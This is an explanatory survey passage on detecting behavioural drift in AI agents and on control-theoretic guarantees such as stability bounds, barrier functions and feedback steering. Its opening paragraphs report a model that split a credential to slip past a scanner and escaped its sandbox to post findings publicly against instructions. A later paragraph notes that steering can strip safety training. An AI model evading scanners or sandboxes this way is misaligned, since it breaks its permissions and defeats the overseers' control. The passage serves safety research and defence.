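An agent's behaviour can also change without any single step breaking a rule. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated an agent whose share of safe tool calls fell from 75 to 15 per cent over 200 steps, while the share of calls near the limit of what is allowed rose from 20 to 75 per cent. The agent never used a forbidden tool, so the rule checker never intervened. A score measuring how far the agent had moved from its early behaviour crossed its threshold about 126 steps after the drift began. A fixed program chose the tools instead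 of a language model, so the experiment shows that such a score can detect drift the rule checker misses, but not how well it would work on a real agent.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar problem with a real model, which the company built to work alone for long periods and used internally. Once, the model tried to obtain other participants' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the complete credential never passed through the scanner. Another time, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the open internet, and then posted its results publicly on GitHub, although its instructions allowed it to post them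 only on Slack.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs and trained the model to retain them.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It says the first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious and that OpenAI has since been reducing unnecessary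 interruptions. By July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is limited evidence, because OpenAI might not have noticed a circumvention that the monitor missed.

### When there is no baseline

Every detector compares behaviour with a baseline, but normal behaviour changes during a conversation. If a user who has been asking about code mentions a death in the family, the answers should change in vocabulary, length and tone. A detector based on embeddings would respond to this change as strongly as to harmful drift. Litchiowong makes a similar distinction for people. Two speakers may seem to disagree about the meaning of "fine" only because one uses it to end conversations and the other to complain. A fair comparison has to keep the context the same. Asking a fixed test question in a copy of the conversation partly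 does this.

Updating the baseline as the conversation goes on can also hide a slow change. If the baseline is the average of the last 50 scores and the score rises by 0.01 per turn, the score stays about 0.26 above the baseline. An alarm set to go off at a gap of 0.3 would never do so, however far the score rose.

Sometimes a detector has no period of normal behaviour to learn from. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three older models track a changing state, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, for 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60 per cent in the first five turns to about 10 per cent after turn 20. It fell this way even when the questions stayed equally easy, so the conversations meant as examples of normal behaviour deteriorated too. In most configurations, a detector of falling accuracy could not keep false alarms below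 5 per cent at any threshold. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the full conversation, accuracy stayed at 65 to 71 per cent after turn 20.

An operator usually has no correct answers to compare with, so Şenol also tested scores that don't need them. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61 to 8 per cent. The model no longer tracked the state correctly and kept reasoning from the wrong one in much the same words, so an alarm for erratic answers would not have gone off.

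Averaging can also hide a change. When Li simulated a mild decline in quality within one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, but one that tracked each topic separately could.

A single conversation may also contain too little data. For an alarm based on the share of correct answers among the last n, Şenol derives the smallest drop it can detect 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at one check:

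δ = (1.64 · σ₀ + 0.84 · σ₁) / √n

σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer, scored 0 or 1, before and after the drop. With an accuracy of 80 per cent and n = 20, δ is about 24 percentage points. Allowing for 67 checks during the conversation raises δ to 38 points. In simulations of the actual detectors, one conversation was enough to detect only drops of about 50 points.

Combining the scores from several conversations at the same turn makes smaller drops detectable. The simulated detectors could find a drop of 20 points with six conversations and a drop of 10 with 18. However, this works only if the conversations change at about the same time, and it does not identify which one has gone wrong. The operator also needs many unchanged conversations to check the false-alarm rate. Twelve without an alarm are still compatible with a rate of up to 22 per cent, and the operator needs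 59 without an alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent.

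## Can a guarantee be placed around the model instead?

A monitor can stop a language model only after the model's behaviour has changed, and it may miss the change. Engineers can instead assume that the model will sometimes be wrong, build a system around it that limits the damage, and try to prove a property of that system without trusting the model. Suppose a model chooses the target temperature for a greenhouse, and a short program raises any target below 15 °C to 15 °C and lowers any target above 30 °C to 30 °C. If the heating and cooling work, the greenhouse stays roughly between those temperatures whatever the model writes.

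### Input-to-state stability

The definitions of stability so far concern a single disturbance, after which the system runs on by itself. A fallible model disturbs the system around it again and again. Input-to-state stability (ISS) covers this case. It requires the effect of the starting state to die out, and the remaining deviation to stay within a limit set by the largest disturbance. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, give the usual definition:

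‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖d‖)

Here ‖x(t)‖ is the distance from equilibrium at time t, and sup ‖d‖ is the largest size of the disturbance up to then. The function β shrinks to zero over time, and γ is zero without a disturbance and grows with sup ‖d‖.

The system x(k+1) = 0.9 · x(k) + d(k) has this property. If the size of d never exceeds 0.2, the disturbances together contribute at most 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2. A run that starts at 50 is therefore within about 2.3 of zero after 50 steps.

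Some nonlinear systems tolerate only small disturbances. For example, under the rule x(k+1) = 0.5 · x(k) + x(k)³, x stays at zero if it starts there and nothing disturbs it. Adding 0.1 at every step makes x settle near 0.22, but adding 0.15 makes it grow without bound.

The heater or robot that a language model directs can have this property, even though a useful language model cannot, as the example of an added "not" showed.

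### A slow model above a fast controller

Du and Chan survey systems in which language models help to run machines and networks, and recommend using the model as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes, the model reads measurements and instructions and returns a set of parameters, such as target values or limits. A conventional controller, which reacts within milliseconds, uses these parameters until new ones arrive, so it keeps the old ones if a call to the model fails. Du and Chan apply existing methods from networked control for delays, lost messages and rounded signals to slow answers, failed calls and parameters written as tokens.

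A wrong answer can be treated as a disturbance to the rest of the system. Du and Chan write the model's output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal choice and δ is the error. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in θ, the error changes that output by at most L · ‖δ‖. In the greenhouse, suppose the ideal target is 22 °C, the model outputs 24 °C, and the controller adds 0.5 kilowatts of heat per degree. The error then adds a disturbance of 1 kilowatt. If the system is input-to-state stable with the ideal parameters and the error is bounded, the final deviation should stay within a limit that grows with the error and with the time between calls.

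Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem". Anyone who wants a proof has to supply the missing parts for a particular system, and the bound on the error is the hardest. They assume that it is bounded in probability:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ p(ε)

The left side is the probability that the error exceeds ε, and p is a function of ε. The condition excludes no model until someone specifies p, because every model satisfies it when p is 1. To be useful, p would have to be small, and the bound would have to hold in every situation the model might encounter. Sampling can bound the rate of bad answers to one prompt, but nobody can list all the prompts in advance.

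A small error probability per call also gives little protection over a long run. Suppose each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error larger than ε, and the greenhouse program calls the model every ten minutes. After a week, or about 1,000 calls, the chance of at least one such error is 63 per cent if the calls are independent. The ISS formula depends on the largest disturbance so far, so the limit based on ε is no longer guaranteed once a larger error occurs. A version for random disturbances could limit the probability of a large deviation instead, but it would still need a known p.

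Later in the survey, Du and Chan concede that the error "is not yet a bounded disturbance". A model can be confident and wrong, so its token probabilities are not a measure of its error rate. Du and Chan call a bound on this error the most important open theoretical problem in the field, and report that there are almost no stability proofs for such systems. New parameters also change the controller's rules, and switching between rules that are each stable can make the system unstable. The survey found hardly any analysis of this switching either.

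A fixed limit on the parameters solves part of the problem. If targets are restricted to 15 to 30 °C and the ideal target is 22 °C, the target can be wrong by at most 8 degrees. A short program enforces this limit, and engineers can check that program completely. They still have to prove that the controller is stable for every permitted target and every change between targets. That proof would cover the temperature of the greenhouse but not the survival of the seedlings, since a week at 30 °C may still kill them.

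### A barrier for text

Engineers use control barrier functions to keep a state inside a permitted set, such as a car inside its lane. To apply the idea to text, they need a classifier that gives every unfinished text a safety score h, which is positive for acceptable text and zero at the limit. For a system that runs in steps, a common rule is

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now)

where α is the largest fraction by which the score may shrink in one step. With h = 0.4 and α = 0.25, the next score must be at least 0.3, and the one after that at least 0.225. After k steps the score is at least 0.4 × 0.75ᵏ, which is always above zero. A text that starts on the acceptable side therefore stays there, as judged by this classifier, and the proof requires no knowledge of how the model works.

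A filter enforces the rule before the program picks a token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and adding them to the text would give scores of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.5. The filter removes the most likely token, because its score of 0.1 is below the required 0.3, and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. A score of 0.1 would still be acceptable on its own, but a text that approaches the limit this quickly may soon have no acceptable continuation.

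The proof assumes that at least one token always satisfies the rule. If none does, the program has to stop or delete some of the text. Scores for unfinished sentences are also unreliable. A classifier may flag "I could kill" before the model has added "for a coffee".

Changing tokens can make the text worse. *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (2024) reports this for GeDi and CriticControl, two earlier methods that adjust every token, using perplexity as the measure. Higher perplexity means the text is less predictable to a language model, and often less natural. GPT-2's ordinary output had a perplexity of 5.6, compared with 29.0 under GeDi and 69.3 under CriticControl. A barrier filter changes the probabilities only when a candidate breaks the rule, so it should do less damage, but how much less depends on how often it acts.

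### Steering the first token

Filters of this kind, such as Miyaoka and Inoue's (2024), act after the model has computed the probabilities of the next token. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025), Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada propose acting earlier, inside the layers. They place an extra token before the prompt and let a controller change its vector freely at every layer. This vector affects the other tokens through attention, including the last one, from which the model predicts the next token. A classifier then scores the toxicity of the text with the predicted token added, and h is a fixed threshold minus this score.

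Silvestre and colleagues treat the passage through the layers as continuous motion so they can use calculus. The controller moves the first token's vector, which changes how fast the last token's vector moves, so it affects h only after a delay. Similarly, a car's brake changes its speed, not its position, so a driver has to start braking some distance before a wall. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero.

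The paper's main result is that a smooth toxicity classifier yields a valid barrier function for almost every choice of attention weights. The classifier's score must also be sensitive to small changes in the last token's vector wherever the text is at or beyond the limit. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open how to design the controller.

"Almost every" leaves a gap in the argument, because the proof considers one state of the model at a time and the exceptional weights can differ from state to state. Similarly, for any given number x, almost every number a differs from x, but no a differs from every x. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) note that the exceptions can depend on the state, and they require checking the actual weights over the whole region in which the model operates.

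Singh and colleagues also address a weakness of barrier functions in general. The rule with α = 0.25 allows a score of 0.4 to fall to about 0.001 in 20 steps, so a tiny error in the score could hide a violation. They add a margin ε and a function that grows without limit as h approaches it, such as

V = log(h / (h − ε))

With ε = 0.1, V rises from 0.29 at h = 0.4 to 4.6 at h = 0.101. The controller has to keep V from growing too large, which keeps h above the margin. In simulations with a small transformer, the new method kept the score further from the limit than an ordinary barrier function did. The proof assumes that the controller acts continuously, but a program acts in steps.

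A margin can also allow for a known error in the classifier. The method needs a smooth classifier, so developers may have to replace the real one with an approximation. If their outputs never differ by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.10 for the approximation ensures a margin of at least 0.07 for the real classifier.

Singh and colleagues say their guarantees cover the idealised model and its score, not the behaviour of a deployed language model. The idealised model has no separate layers, rounding or random sampling. If the program samples a different token from the one the classifier scored, the proof does not cover the result. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions to the internal vectors as they change from token to token, which is closer to ordinary generation, but its safe region is also learned from data. All these methods act while the model is in use because further training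 is expensive, according to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026).

### Feedback from layer to layer

Developers who steer a model through its residual stream often use a vector r(k) for each layer k. This vector is the average activation for texts with the desired property minus the average for texts without it, so it is a difference of averages like the Assistant Axis. In the peer-reviewed paper *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) interpret this difference as the error in a feedback loop.

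Adding a multiple of r(k) at each layer then corresponds to proportional control, the simplest kind of feedback. A car's cruise control that worked this way would open the throttle in proportion to the missing speed. On a hill the car would stay slightly too slow, because without missing speed there would be no extra throttle. An integral term adds up past errors and keeps increasing the throttle until the error is gone, but it can then overshoot. A derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues combine all three:

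u(k) = Kp · r(k) + Ki · (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + Kd · (r(k) − r(k−1))

The numbers Kp, Ki and Kd set the strength of each term, and the program adds u(k) to the activations at layer k.

Their stability analysis follows the average error e from layer to layer, using a linear approximation near the desired activations:

e(k+1) = A(k) · (e(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

A(k) is the average Jacobian of the layer, and w(k) contains the differences between individual texts. Suppose no layer amplifies an error by more than a factor of M. With proportional control alone, the error is input-to-state stable if q = M · |1 − Kp| is below 1, and the remaining error is at most the largest w divided by 1 − q. For M = 5 and Kp = 0.9, q is 0.5, so the remaining error is at most twice the largest w.

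The paper's proof for the integral term contains a sign error, and the stated conditions do not guarantee stability. Suppose the error is a single number, every layer multiplies it by −0.5, and Kp = 1, Ki = 0.2 and Kd = 0. The conditions hold, but the sum of past errors eventually grows by about 9 per cent per layer. Nguyen and colleagues observed that real layers tend to preserve the direction of the error, which would exclude this example, but their proof does not use that observation. The stability proof for all three terms relies on the faulty integral proof.

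Even a correct proof would cover only the average over a set of texts. If steering overshoots the target by 1 on half of the texts and undershoots it by 1 on the other half, the average error is zero even though every text misses the target. The analysis also treats depth in the network as time, so the proof does not show that a conversation stays on target from turn to turn. The program calculates the vectors beforehand from training texts and adds the same ones to every answer, without measuring any error while a user is talking to the model.

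The measurements are more encouraging. The table shows the share of continuations of 1,000 prompts that a classifier and Llama 3 8B each labeled toxic, along with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The "proportional" column gives results for the same steering method without the other two terms.

| Model and measure | No steering | Proportional | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxic according to the classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
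| Gemma 2 2B, toxic according to Llama 3 8B | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU accuracy | 53.1% | 51.8% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, toxic according to the classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama 3 8B, toxic according to Llama 3 8B | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU accuracy | 65.3% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

The reduction was about eightfold when judged by the classifier but only three- to fivefold when judged by language models, although Nguyen and colleagues claim about eightfold for both. Most of the improvement came from proportional steering. For Gemma, the further gain in the first two rows was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

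The same method can also remove a model's safety training, because the mathematics is the same whether the target is safe or harmful. When Nguyen and colleagues used the model's average activations on harmless requests as the target for its activations on harmful ones, 94.9 per cent of their attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, compared with 93.3 per cent for the usual steering vector.

### When a guarantee about something else is enough

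None of these proofs concerns the meaning of the text. "Take eight tablets every hour" is polite, so a toxicity classifier may give it an excellent score. If someone knew the largest possible gap between the classifier's score and a correct judgement, a margin of that size could turn a guarantee about the score into one about harm. Nobody knows this gap for all possible texts, and for the tablet example it may span the whole scale.

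A filter also gives less assurance when the model is more likely to produce harmful text, because the harmful continuations that the classifier misses make up a larger share of what gets through. Suppose 90 of 100 possible continuations are harmful, and the classifier recognises 90 per cent of the harmful ones and passes all the harmless ones. Nine harmful and ten harmless continuations get through, so almost half of the permitted text is harmful. If only 10 of the 100 were harmful, the share would be about 1 per cent.

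A guarantee of this kind is sufficient when a program can measure and prevent the harm itself. Du and Chan describe SwarmGPT, in which a language model plans a dance for a group of drones and a separate program corrects the flight paths to avoid collisions. If that program works and its model of the drones is accurate, the drones do not collide, however bad the plan is. The program does not need to understand the choreography to prevent collisions, but the drones could still form an offensive message.

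The same reasoning applies to an agent with a payment account. If the bank refuses to pay more than €100 a day, the agent cannot spend more than €3,000 in 30 days, though its purchases may still be useless. When a model writes software, developers can check the code before it runs. In LLM4PLC, another system in the survey, a language model writes code for industrial machines and conventional tools verify it before use. The proof then applies to the finished code, so the model's behaviour no longer matters once the machine is running.

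The limit has to apply to the harmful effect, not to one way of causing it. OpenAI's scanner looked for a login credential, which the model could disguise. Blocking access to the other participants' private solutions would have worked however the model wrote the credential.
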